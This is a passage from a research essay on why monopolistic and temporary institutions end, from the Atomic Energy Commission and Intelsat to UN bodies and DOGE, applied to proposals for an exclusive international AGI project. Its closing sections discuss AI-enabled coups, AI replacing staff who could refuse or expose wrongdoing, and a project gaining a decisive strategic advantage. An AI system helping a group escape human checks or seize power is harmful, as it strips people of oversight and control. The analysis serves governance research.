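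The Commission supported both changes, which counts against the theory that agencies defend everything they hold, but it gave up little. It spent most of its money on weapons, and a private nuclear industry gave it more to promote and regulate. Combining those roles later became its main weakness. By the early 1970s critics argued that an agency that promoted nuclear power could not be trusted to police its safety, and after the 1973 oil embargo the government wanted one agency for research on all kinds of energy. In October 1974 Congress voted to abolish the Commission, which closed the following January. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, while a new energy research agency took over the weapons work and the laboratories and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

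Abolishing the Commission therefore did little to end the monopoly, since private ownership of reactors had been legal for 20 years and of fuel for 10. The parts still closed to private parties in 1974 moved to other departments and remain closed. No private person may make or own a nuclear weapon, and Restricted Data still exists. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had used no secret documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

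The continuing-need explanation fits this division fairly well. The government kept weapons and weapon designs in its own hands because they might spread, and that reason is as strong now as it was in 1946. It owned reactor fuel partly because the fuel was scarce, and the scarcity did not last. Congress could also open the civilian side more easily because no constituency lost a valuable right. Utilities and manufacturers gained, and the contractors who ran the weapons plants kept their contracts.

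### Intelsat's temporary terms

In the early 1960s the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted a worldwide system quickly. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, explains that the government also worried about leaving satellites to the telephone company AT&T, whose planned network would probably have served only rich countries. Washington wanted to reach poorer countries before the Soviet Union did. In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build a global system with foreign partners.

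European governments briefly considered a rival system, but they had no rockets or satellites for it, so they negotiated jointly for the best terms they could get. In August 1964 they joined Canada, Japan and Australia in accepting an agreement that favoured the United States, on condition that everyone would renegotiate it later. Both sides expected Europe to be in a stronger position by then.

Each member's vote equalled its share of the costs, which depended on its estimated telephone traffic. Comsat, voting for the United States, began with 61 per cent, the European members together had 30.5 per cent, and Canada, Japan and Australia had the remaining 8.5. UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) shows how the rules protected the American share:

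- New members could take no more than 17 per cent between them, and all the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. Comsat's share could not fall below 0.83 × 61, or 50.6 per cent, so nothing could pass without it.
- On 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, charges and the choice of satellites, Comsat needed partners with another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia did not have enough, so at least one European member had to agree.
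- If the members could not agree within 60 days on certain early budgets, contracts and launches, 8.5 per cent was enough. The three non-European allies could then supply it.

Forethought gives Comsat's opening share as 60.1 per cent, which looks like an error for 61.0. If the share had started at 60.1 per cent, new members could have reduced it to 49.9 per cent, so the United States would not have had a guaranteed majority.

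Comsat held most of the votes in Intelsat and also managed the system. An early dispute over which satellite to build first shows its influence. NASA needed better communications with its ships in the Atlantic and offered to pay for a slightly improved version of Intelsat's first satellite. The Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that more European countries could use. According to *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025), a history by a former Comsat and Intelsat manager, Comsat's vice-president, who chaired the committee, persuaded the members to build NASA's satellite first.

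### Three years late

The members agreed to try to have permanent terms in force by 1 January 1970, but the 1964 agreement was to remain in effect until a new one replaced it. A deadlock would therefore have preserved American control, which gave the United States a clear interest in slow talks. Forethought found that the United States had sought to make the temporary terms last as long as possible.

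Governments met in Washington for a month in early 1969 and again a year later, with three committee meetings in between. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that broke the impasse. A working group spent the rest of 1970 turning it into a draft, a final conference settled the text in May 1971, and the new agreement came into force on 12 February 1973.

It needed the approval of two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the shares, so the United States could have blocked it indefinitely. Several things probably persuaded it not to. Any member could leave on three months' notice, and a global telephone system is worth little without other countries to call. Europe was also developing its own satellites. And by 1971 the United States already had what it most wanted from the early years, a system that covered the world in time to broadcast the 1969 Moon landing.

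The permanent agreement reduced American control considerably. United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes on the board. Major decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, which the United States could still block alone, or the support of all but three of the board's governors. The United States could therefore lose if no more than two other governors sided with it. Comsat's contract as manager ended in 1979. According to *The New Cable-TV Act*, on James Goodale's website, Comsat's voting share had fallen to 24 per cent by the mid-1980s because other countries were using the satellites more.

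The promise to renegotiate thus did what the Europeans had hoped, about three years late. But it put a time limit only on American control, not on Intelsat's monopoly. The 1971 agreement had no end date, and Intelsat's members still declared that they aimed for a "single global" system.

### How the satellite monopoly opened

Intelsat's monopoly was looser in law than the Atomic Energy Commission's. None of the 15 articles of the 1964 agreement forbids a member to join a regional system, although Forethought states that the agreement disallowed such systems. The commitment to a single system appears in the preamble. The United States was able to enforce it in practice because no other Western country could launch a large communications satellite until Europe's Ariane rocket flew in 1979. France and Germany had to use an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite in 1974, and the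 United States agreed only on the condition that they not use the satellite commercially.

After 1973 a member that wanted its own international satellite system for public telephone or television traffic had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid "significant economic harm" to the organization. For a domestic system, Intelsat could consider only whether the satellites would interfere with its own, and the agreement did not apply to military systems. Even on economic harm, the members' findings were only recommendations, which a government could ignore if it was willing to offend its partners.

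Domestic satellites appeared in Canada in 1972 and the United States in 1974, and a European regional system followed in the early 1980s. Meanwhile, Pelton reports, Intelsat's yearly charge for a telephone circuit fell from $64,000 in 1965 to $10,000 in the early 1980s, even though prices in general had more than doubled. But Intelsat sold its circuits to the national telephone companies that owned it, and most of these were monopolies too. They kept their own prices high and used the savings to subsidize other services or, in poorer countries, to earn foreign currency. In many countries, these owners also decided whether a rival satellite company could operate there.

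American companies that expected to undercut the monopoly opposed it, as did large customers such as banks. The Orion Satellite Corporation applied to the Federal Communications Commission in March 1983 for permission to compete, and four others followed by the end of May 1984, according to the agency. President Ronald Reagan decided in their favour that November, declaring separate systems "required in the national interest" in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* (1984) and promising to consult Intelsat about them. The 1962 law that created Comsat already allowed additional systems on that ground, so he did not need a vote in Congress or at Intelsat.

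In 1985 the regulator barred the new companies from connecting their satellites to public telephone networks, in order to protect Intelsat's "core" revenue, according to the FCC, but they could sell private networks to businesses and carry television. One of them, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened the same year, and cables took most of Intelsat's telephone business. GAO's *Telecommunications*, a 1996 report by Congress's auditors, found that cables were the main source of competition in international calls. Intelsat had never had exclusive rights over cables, so rules protecting it from rival satellites could not keep them out.

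Accounts of the last step, privatization, emphasize different causes. Forethought points to the end of the Cold War, after which Washington had less reason to subsidize a system for poorer countries, and to competition that forced prices down everywhere. *Telecommunications* (Hecker, 2005), testimony to Congress from the same auditors, describes pressure from rivals, who complained that Intelsat paid little tax and could not be sued, and from some of its owners, who thought an organization of governments made decisions too slowly to compete. In 1999 the members decided to turn it into a company. In 2000 Congress made the new company's access to the American market depend on full privatization, and the members transferred the business on 18 July 2001.

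By 2005 private investors had bought out Intelsat's former owners, and in July 2025 SES, a satellite company from Luxembourg, took over the business. A small intergovernmental body, now called ITSO, still checks that SES keeps serving countries that depend on the old network. It also protects its members' claim to the orbital positions and radio frequencies that Intelsat used, and has 149 member states according to ITSO (2025). At its meeting in Washington this autumn, members debated how to keep those obligations in force after the takeover, and France defended coverage of its overseas territories, according to Télé Satellite et Numérique's *ITSO : la France défend la couverture satellitaire de l'outre-mer*. France at least still sees a use for ITSO. But an ITSO working group plan also aims to ensure the organization's own "resilience" and make it "stronger", terms that staff and members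 of ageing institutions tend to use when they redefine their mission.

### Who could end each monopoly

| | Atomic energy | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the monopoly | Act of Congress | Treaty, American rockets, members' control of telephone networks |
| Who could open it | Congress and the president | Members jointly, or a major member acting alone |
| Rivals outside it | Foreign governments | Regional systems, private companies, cables |
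| First opening | Private reactors, 1954 | Domestic satellites, 1972 |
| What remains | Weapons monopoly, secrecy, a regulator | A small supervisory body |

The United States could open either monopoly without anyone's permission. Congress opened atomic energy by ordinary law. The satellite agreement required consultation, but the United States was Intelsat's largest user and had the companies, rockets and customers to support a rival, so other members could do little to stop it. A small member with the same legal rights could not have opened the market in this way. If the change had required approval from two-thirds of Intelsat's members, the national telephone companies might have delayed it for years.

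Outside competitors mattered in both cases. Britain and the Soviet Union could not compete for American electricity customers, but they made the politicians who controlled the American atomic monopoly fear that it would lose the country prestige and export orders. Cables and private satellites took customers directly from Intelsat, whose owners responded by giving up the structure that slowed them down.

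Foreign competition does not always open a monopoly, though. Britain had the same rivals as the United States and was ahead in civilian nuclear power in 1956, yet its nuclear power stations stayed in state ownership until 1996. The British government had nationalized the electricity industry in the 1940s, so there were no private utilities seeking to enter the field. The American result probably depended on having companies ready to use the technology and a government that already preferred private ownership.

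Two cases can support only limited conclusions. The United States led both monopolies, and it set up Intelsat partly to prevent a private monopoly, so its politicians were already uneasy about exclusive rights. Both technologies had ordinary commercial uses that governments could separate, at least roughly, from the dangerous or strategic ones. The monopoly lasted much longer where they could not, as with enriched uranium. The Soviet Union stayed outside both monopolies, so neither case shows how long a monopoly lasts when every country able to build a rival has agreed not to.

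## Temporary bodies that ended on time or were abolished

The US Atomic Energy Commission had no end date and closed after 28 years. Other bodies had a closing date or a finite task and closed roughly on schedule, some of them early. Any account of why temporary bodies survive must also explain why these closed, even though several had large staffs, powerful clients or unfinished work.

### Relief after the Second World War

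In November 1943, 44 governments founded the UN Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA) to bring food, medicine and machinery to countries freed from occupation. In August 1945 its governing council decided that shipments should stop at the end of 1946 in Europe and three months later in Asia. UNRRA overran by some months, finishing most of its work in Europe in June 1947 and in China at the end of that year.

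The United States had one vote on UNRRA's council but paid nearly three-quarters of the cost, and much of the aid went to countries such as Poland and Yugoslavia that were coming under communist rule. In 1946 American and British officials refused to pay for another round. UNRRA's director-general, Fiorello La Guardia, proposed a UN food fund to carry on the work, but the United States rejected that too. Europeans were still hungry when UNRRA closed, but the United States preferred to help them in another way, and in 1947 Congress voted money for relief that American officials would control.

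The International Refugee Organization (IRO) took over the refugees in UNRRA's care. Its founders expected it to finish by June 1950, but it closed in early 1952. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) reports that the IRO had nearly 2,900 international officials in 1949. Organizations that large rarely close. The standard database has no staff figure for the IRO, so a search for large organizations that closed would miss it.

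Dijkstra and Debre ask why members of the International Refugee Organization (IRO) did not give it a new task, as NATO's members later did for NATO. The IRO's main assets were refugee camps in Western Europe, which were of little use for anything else. The United States paid more than half of its total budget of about $400 million and wanted to stop. Managers cut the staff to 1,684 by the end of 1950 and 677 a year later, leaving few people who might have lobbied for an extension. The IRO had also resettled about a million people, mainly in the United States, Australia, Israel and Canada, and once they had new homes, they had no reason to campaign for it to continue.

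### An election and a fifty-year treaty

In 1978 the Security Council approved a plan for a UN mission to supervise elections in Namibia, which South Africa governed and refused to give up. The mission was to last up to 12 months, but South Africa delayed its start for ten years. In December 1988 South Africa agreed to leave as part of a deal that also removed Cuban troops from neighbouring Angola. The mission, called the UN Transition Assistance Group, began work on 1 April 1989. Namibians elected an assembly that November, the country became independent on 21 March 1990, and the mission left on schedule.

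The UN mission in Western Sahara was also supposed to hold a vote, but it never did. In Namibia, people could vote if they were born there, had a parent who was, or had lived there for four years, so officials did not have to settle tens of thousands of disputed claims. Above all, South Africa had already decided to leave Namibia. The soldiers and police in the Namibia mission were on loan from their governments and had jobs to return to.

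The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community took effect on 23 July 1952 for a term of fifty years and expired on 23 July 2002. By then hardly anyone depended on the Community as a separate organization. Its members had merged its executive with those of the two other European Communities in 1967, so its officials had long worked for a common Commission. In 1991 the Commission recommended letting the treaty lapse at the end of its term, which gave companies and governments a decade to prepare.

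The members kept the parts of the community they still wanted. On the treaty's last day they adopted a regulation that allowed governments to continue subsidizing coal mines, and they put the community's remaining assets, about €1.6 billion, into a fund for coal and steel research.

### American wartime controls

President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to direct factories towards making weapons and to ration metals and rubber. No law gave it a closing date, but everyone understood that it was for the war. Japan surrendered in August 1945, the board cancelled most of its orders within weeks, and President Truman closed it that November. Many of its senior officials were executives whose companies had lent them to the government for a dollar a year. They wanted to return to their firms, which wanted to make cars and refrigerators again. A smaller agency managed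 the remaining shortages until 1947.

The Office of Price Administration, which set maximum prices and rationed goods, closed in 1947. The 1942 law behind its price controls was due to expire in June 1943, and Congress extended it three times. In June 1946 Truman vetoed a fourth extension as too weak, and the controls lapsed. Consumer prices rose by nearly 6 per cent in July. Congress restored weaker controls late that month, but ranchers then held back their cattle, and shops ran out of meat. Truman freed meat prices in October and nearly all other prices in November, after his party lost the congressional elections.

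Polls in 1946 showed large majorities for keeping price controls. But consumers had no organization to match those of the manufacturers and farmers who wanted the controls gone, as Olson's theory of collective action would predict. The expiry date also gave opponents repeated chances to weaken the law. Rent control was the main exception, and some of its wartime rules still apply in New York. Tenants gained a great deal from it and knew exactly how much.

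### A regulator, a clean-up and a cost-cutting office

The Civil Aeronautics Board was a permanent body. From 1938 it decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares, and in forty years it admitted no new major airline. In 1978 Congress passed a law that ended the board's control of routes at the end of 1981 and of fares a year later, and required it to close on 1 January 1985, which it did.

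Olson's theory fits this case badly, because the board was abolished even though a few large airlines benefited from it at the expense of millions of passengers. But high fares had not made the airlines rich, because they competed for passengers with better meals and frequent, half-empty flights, which used up much of the gain. United, the largest airline, supported deregulation, as did the board's chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, who had begun to loosen the rules before Congress acted. Kahn's conduct is evidence that officials don't always defend their agency, but he was an outsider whom President Carter had appointed to pursue deregulation.

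Congress founded the Resolution Trust Corporation in August 1989 to close failed savings banks and sell what they owned. It was due to close by the end of 1996, but in 1993 Congress made the deadline a year earlier. It closed on 31 December 1995, after dealing with 747 institutions that had held about $394 billion in assets. Anyone could count the failed banks that remained, and the buyers of cheap property had no further use for the corporation once the property was sold. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, took over the unfinished work and many of the staff.

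President Trump's order of 20 January 2025 created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary organization rather than a real department, to cut federal spending, and set it to end on 4 July 2026. Mion (2026) reports in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* that it closed on that date. By its own count, DOGE had saved $215 billion, about a tenth of the $2 trillion that Elon Musk, its public leader, had first suggested.

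According to *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy* (Williams, 2026), DOGE had in practice stopped working late in 2025. Musk had left in May of that year, and the government's personnel office had taken over many of DOGE's functions, so it had little left to defend by its official expiry date. The order that set this date also renamed an older technology office the US DOGE Service, but gave that office no end date.

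### What the closed bodies had in common

The table compares the nine bodies with three from earlier sections that long outlasted their first term. "Funder" means whoever paid for the body or voted to fund it.

| Body | Planned end | Actual end | Countable task | Funder wanted out | Few lasting beneficiaries | Jobs elsewhere for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNRRA | March 1947 | 1947 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
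| IRO | June 1950 | Early 1952 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| UN mission in Namibia | March 1990 | March 1990 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coal and Steel Community | July 2002 | July 2002 | No | No | No | Yes |
| War Production Board | End of the war | November 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Office of Price Administration | June 1943 | 1947 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Civil Aeronautics Board | None until 1978 | January 1985 | No | Yes | No | Partly |
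| Resolution Trust Corporation | December 1996 | December 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DOGE | July 2026 | July 2026 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| *UNRWA* | June 1951 (works money) | Still operating | No | Yes, since 2018 | No | No |
| *UNHCR* | December 1953 | Still operating | No | No | No | No |
| *Canadian wheat monopoly* | Five-year renewals | 2012 | No | No | No | No |

The clearest difference between the bodies that closed and those that survived is whether staff had somewhere to go. Eight of the nine closed bodies had at least a partial answer to where their employees would go, and none of the three survivors did. Having a closing date made little difference, since all three survivors had an end or renewal date at first. Countable tasks and short-lived beneficiaries were also common among the bodies that closed, but the Coal and Steel Community had neither and still ended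 on the day its founders chose.

These entries are judgements made knowing which bodies closed. In 1951 the task of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, looked almost as countable as the IRO's, since both agencies were mainly helping Europeans uprooted by the same war. The IRO's task looks finite now partly because the IRO closed. The nine cases were also chosen because they ended, so they cannot show how much each feature mattered or how many bodies with the same features are still open.

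*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, tracks 532 intergovernmental organizations from 1815 to 2014. The risk that an organization would die did not change significantly when a single member left, but it was roughly three times as high when about a third of members left. Departures by the strongest country in a region were associated with survival, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute to the reforms that such exits can provoke.

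That last result is weaker than it looks, because it rests on only 39 yearly observations in which a regional power withdrew. No organization died in any of them, but organizations died in only 0.7 per cent of all yearly observations. At that rate, there would be roughly a three in four chance of seeing no deaths in 39 observations even if the withdrawals made no difference.

The study also does not measure what happened to UNRRA and the IRO, where the United States remained a member, refused to give more money and pressed for closure rather than leaving the other members to carry on. Even that may not be enough to close an agency. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestine refugees, survived the loss of American money because other donors kept paying and a majority of the General Assembly kept renewing its mandate.

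### Where the work went

The work of many of these bodies continued after they closed. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, traced what happened to 26 major international organizations after their closure. They gave each up to three points for legal and institutional continuity, if another body took over its functions, copied its structure or named it in legal texts. They gave up to three more for assets, if its property, a substantial share of its staff, or everything it owned was transferred.

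Other institutions fully replaced nine of the 26 and partly replaced 12. Only five were not replaced at all, including the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet bloc's economic council, COMECON. Most of these five had depended on one dominant member that lost power or interest.

The scale counts some weak connections as an afterlife. The International Institute of Agriculture in Rome stopped working around 1939. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) began in the United States, did not mention the institute in its constitution, and received only the institute's library and archives. The FAO moved to Rome in 1951 after Italy offered it a building, and two-thirds of its staff declined to go. Dijkstra and colleagues still have reasonable grounds for counting this as an afterlife, because governments that had lost one agricultural organization promptly built another with much the same functions.

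States often avoid naming a successor body even when they want one. The Soviet Union resented the League of Nations, which had expelled it in 1939, and the United States had never joined. The founders of the UN therefore wrote a new charter that did not mention the League, then took over its Geneva headquarters and about 200 of its officials. Replacing a body also lets members avoid taking on its expenses. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, accepted the archives of the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics but not its staff, whose salaries would have been a large expense.

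Dijkstra and Debre's earlier list of 21 major organizations that closed gives a cause for 19. By their coding, 12 closed because members still wanted the work done but were dissatisfied with the organization or had found another provider. Only three closed because their task was complete or their mandate had expired: the IRO, the Allied commission that governed the Rhineland after the First World War, and the OEEC, which became the OECD.

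The two postwar relief bodies, UNRRA and the IRO, closed within a few years, but three bodies that took up parts of their work, all temporary at first, are still open. In December 1946 the UN used money left over from UNRRA to start an emergency fund for children, which became UNICEF, and made it permanent in 1953. The IRO handed its case files to UNHCR, whose first High Commissioner insisted that it was not the IRO's successor because it did not run camps or charter ships. A "provisional" committee for moving migrants out of Europe, founded in 1951 with many of the IRO's ships, took over the shipping and is now the International Organization for Migration.

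When Congress passed the 1978 law abolishing the Civil Aeronautics Board, it feared that airlines would abandon small towns, so the law also subsidized flights to them for ten years. Congress extended the subsidy for another ten and then, in 1996, made it permanent.

### The court that followed two courts

The Security Council created tribunals for crimes in the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and for the genocide in Rwanda in 1994. In 2003 it asked them to finish by 2010. Some of the most wanted suspects were still free at that point. The Rwanda tribunal closed in December 2015 and the Yugoslavia tribunal in December 2017.

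The Council had already founded a successor body, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, and called it a "small, temporary and efficient structure". According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Mechanism had an initial term of four years and continues for further two-year periods unless the Council decides otherwise.

The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT) has almost no trials left. Félicien Kabuga, whom prosecutors accused of financing the Rwandan genocide, died in May 2026, and the judges closed his case. The IRMCT still supervises prison sentences, keeps the archives, helps national prosecutors and protects about 3,200 victims and witnesses, a figure its president, Gatti Santana, gave the Security Council in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, International Residual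 Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals Head Highlights Court's*. She has supported moving the archives and some of the help for prosecutors to the UN Secretariat. She also described further staff cuts and accepted that other institutions might take over the long-term duties, according to the IRMCT's *President Gatti Santana briefs the UN Security Council*.

In February 2026 the UN's internal auditors found that the tasks of its war crimes mechanism were still relevant but its structure was "no longer fit for purpose". They warned that, without a plan for finishing its work, the mechanism might operate for longer than it should. Security Council members agreed in June that nobody had meant it to be permanent, but differed on how fast to close it, according to UN News' *Security Council weighs future of UN war crimes mechanism as closure nears* (2026).

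The prosecutor's term is one part of the mechanism that lapses unless the Council acts, and it was due to end on 30 June. *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?* (Latif, 2026) reports that Russia, with China's support, tried to make the term's renewal depend on setting a date for closing the whole mechanism. Most other members refused, and the term ended without an agreement.

Russia's foreign ministry then announced that the mechanism had ceased to exist, blaming inefficiency and bureaucratic attempts to prolong its own mandate, according to the Russian state media report *Русија* (Sputnik Србија, 2026). On 6 August nine Council members rejected that claim and said the mechanism was still operating under its statute and the Council's resolutions (Γαραντζιώτη, *Εννέα χώρες απορρίπτουν τον ρωσικό ισχυρισμό περί παύσης λειτουργίας του Μηχανισμού*, 2026). Russia's reading has some support, because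 the founding resolution ties each new two-year period to a review and the Council could not agree on its usual text for the 2026 review. But the nine members have the better case, because the resolution requires a decision to stop the mechanism and the Council has taken none.

Russia can veto any resolution that extends the prosecutor's term, and the United States, Britain or France can veto any resolution that closes the mechanism. The Council could still break the deadlock by moving the mechanism's duties elsewhere one at a time. Archives are fairly easy to move, but witness protection is harder because it may have to continue for decades. Russia wants national authorities and UN bodies to take over everything that remains, but people who testified against a country's former leaders may not want that country's police to know where they live.

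## Why an exclusive AGI developer could be harder to end

Governments and rivals ended many of the earlier institutions from outside. The United States stopped funding UNRRA and the IRO, the two postwar relief agencies, and private satellites and undersea cables took Intelsat's customers. An AGI consortium with the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI might eventually escape such pressures. The argument for this is based partly on the history of older institutions and partly on forecasts about AI, and its most alarming parts are forecasts.

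### What the proposals provide for

In January 2026, Forethought published a draft treaty by William MacAskill for an AGI project modeled on Intelsat. MacAskill calls its terms interim, and members would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived.

Votes would follow share ownership. The United States would own 52 per cent, the eight other founding members 15 per cent between them, and all countries in good standing 10 per cent. A country would lose its good standing if it trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. An amendment would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could block any amendment, because everyone else would hold only 48 per cent between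 them. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 per cent of the votes, and the other founders' 15 per cent would be just enough if all eight agreed.

The United States might be able to rewrite the treaty alone. The draft has no rule for counting company-owned shares, which would carry no votes, or unsold shares. If those shares are left out of the total, the United States would start with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which would be enough. MacAskill's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring six of the nine founders to agree to major decisions, but the treaty text lacks that rule, possibly by mistake. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as unfinished research that the organization does not currently plan to continue.

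A more serious gap is that the draft has no provision for members missing the deadline. It sets a deadline for new terms but no expiry date for the interim ones, so the interim terms would probably stay in force, with the United States still holding 52 per cent. The draft also has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention rules that Finke sets out, a member generally cannot leave such a treaty unless the founders meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

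If the members did treat the deadline as an expiry date, the project and the ban on outside development would both lapse. The United States, with half of the project's computing power on its territory, would then be well placed for the race that followed. In the Security Council's vote on Western Sahara, the expiry date gave an advantage to whoever minded a lapse least. The United States could be comfortable whether or not the project lapsed, so it would have little reason to concede much in the talks.

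Intelsat's members replaced their interim terms, but the United States had expected its dominance in satellites to fade anyway. In its study of Intelsat, Forethought warns that the United States might be less willing to give up future influence if its lead in AI were growing.

### AGI as a deadline

A deadline has been tied to AGI once, in a commercial contract whose final form lasted about six months. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would continue until AGI. OpenAI would declare when it had reached AGI, and an independent expert panel would verify the claim, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition and process were unchanged.

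Two months later the companies amended the deal. Under the new terms, described in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The companies did not explain the change, so it does not prove that the trigger was unworkable. But they did replace an event they would have had to argue about with fixed dates. Members of a treaty would find it harder to settle whether AGI had arrived, because those with the most to lose from new terms would have a reason to deny it.

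### Other plans

The 2023 consortium proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues has no end date, and its ban would cover much smaller projects than Forethought's. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a training run), a thousandth of Forethought's 10²⁷. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the 2023 limit, so only the consortium could have trained it. Forethought's ban is also looser because members could train larger models with the project's approval, under supervision to check that the models could not do much AI research on their own. But Forethought's project could move the limit itself, and so decide how far its exclusive right extended.

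*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized countries that have AI researchers and some computing power but cannot match the United States or China alone. The memo, from Oxford's AI governance initiative, also has no provision for ending the partnership. The omission matters less here because the partnership would have no exclusive right to develop advanced AI. If it outlived its purpose, it would waste its members' money but would not stop anyone else from doing the same work.

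Governments could also ban development first and make the creation of an exclusive developer a condition for ending the ban. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from a research institute that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, outlines a draft treaty to prohibit building it. Finke reports that one of the treaty's conditions for ending the ban is the creation of a cautious, globally monitored AI project, but doubts that many governments would want to create something that might become powerful compared with any one of them. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could also keep the ban in force by staying out.

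Finke's own recommendation, an agreement that limits all developers, has the clearest ending. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

| Proposal | Exclusive developer | Planned end | If members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
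| Hausenloy and colleagues | Yes | None | No provision; probably continues |
| Abecassis and colleagues | No | None | No provision |
| Forethought | Yes, with licensed exceptions | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 | No provision; probably continues |
| Finke | No | After five years | Ends, unless they agree to extend it |

### Income and shareholders

An institution that earns its own money can keep operating after the governments that created it want it closed. The Bank for International Settlements funded itself and survived a vote to liquidate it, and the East India Company lent money to the state that chartered it. UNRRA and the IRO, by contrast, had to ask for money each year.

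At first, an AGI project would also have to ask its members for money. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, while Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for a leading run in 2028 and $20.6 billion for the computers. On either estimate, the members would pay for years before the project paid them anything, and any large contributor could threaten to stop paying.

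Later the project might pay money out, and to far more people than the East India Company's shareholders. Forethought reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing, and half of that would be split equally among them. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year (an invented figure), each of 190 countries would receive about $260 million a year from this half alone. A government that voted to end the monopoly would be voting to give up that income.

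Selling shares would also create what Tullock called a transitional gains trap. Late investors would already have paid for years of expected monopoly profit, so they would lose money if the monopoly ended. The history of taxi permits is good evidence that this trap exists, but the claim that an AGI project would make such profits is a forecast.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments respond to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could remove that need without anyone seizing power. By this reasoning, a government that drew most of its revenue from AI would have less reason to listen to voters who wanted the project closed. The argument concerns whole societies and does not depend on a monopoly, but a consortium would add to the problem if many governments drew their revenue from it.

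### Staff who can refuse

All the institutions in the earlier sections depended on people who could resign, refuse orders or talk to journalists. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It points out that coups are difficult partly because even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle.

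It is not obvious whether a project run largely by AI systems would last longer than one run by people. Many of the bodies that survived had staff with nowhere else to go. Such a project would have few employees to campaign for it, which should make it easier to close in that respect. But it would also have few people who could tell the members that the work was finished, or that its managers were hiding something.

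If Hausenloy and colleagues' consortium closed, its scientists would lose their profession along with their jobs, because their non-compete clauses and the ban would leave them nowhere else to do similar work. Few of the staff at UNRRA or the War Production Board lost their profession. The consortium's members could easily fix this problem by waiving the clauses when it closed.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that an American government project give technical staff a protected way to dissent that leads to a decision rather than just a report, because they would be the first to notice a danger. It also recommends that the project's board set limits in advance on what automated researchers may do. Both measures are relevant to the loss of human checks. No developer has yet replaced all the people who could refuse, and any claim that one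 could is a forecast.

### The lead over outsiders

Outside competitors helped to open both the American atomic monopoly and Intelsat's, but the law would hold back an AGI consortium's rivals. Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be possible by 2030. If the consortium trained a model on that scale while Forethought's limit applied to everyone else, it would use 200 times as much computation as any unlicensed rival.

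AI could also widen the lead by doing AI research. Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap between the best systems and the rest to grow if the best ones can match top experts at this research, since each generation would help build the next. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) go further in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, saying that if AI improved fast enough for long enough, the first project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough technological superiority to dominate the world. They say that nobody knows how fast the improvement would be, but that the evidence cannot rule this scenario out.

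A consortium could be harder to check than a company or a single country. A government can take control of a company on its territory, and other countries can threaten a national project with war or refuse to sell it chipmaking machines. A consortium that included every country in the chip supply chain would have more power and fewer potential enemies.

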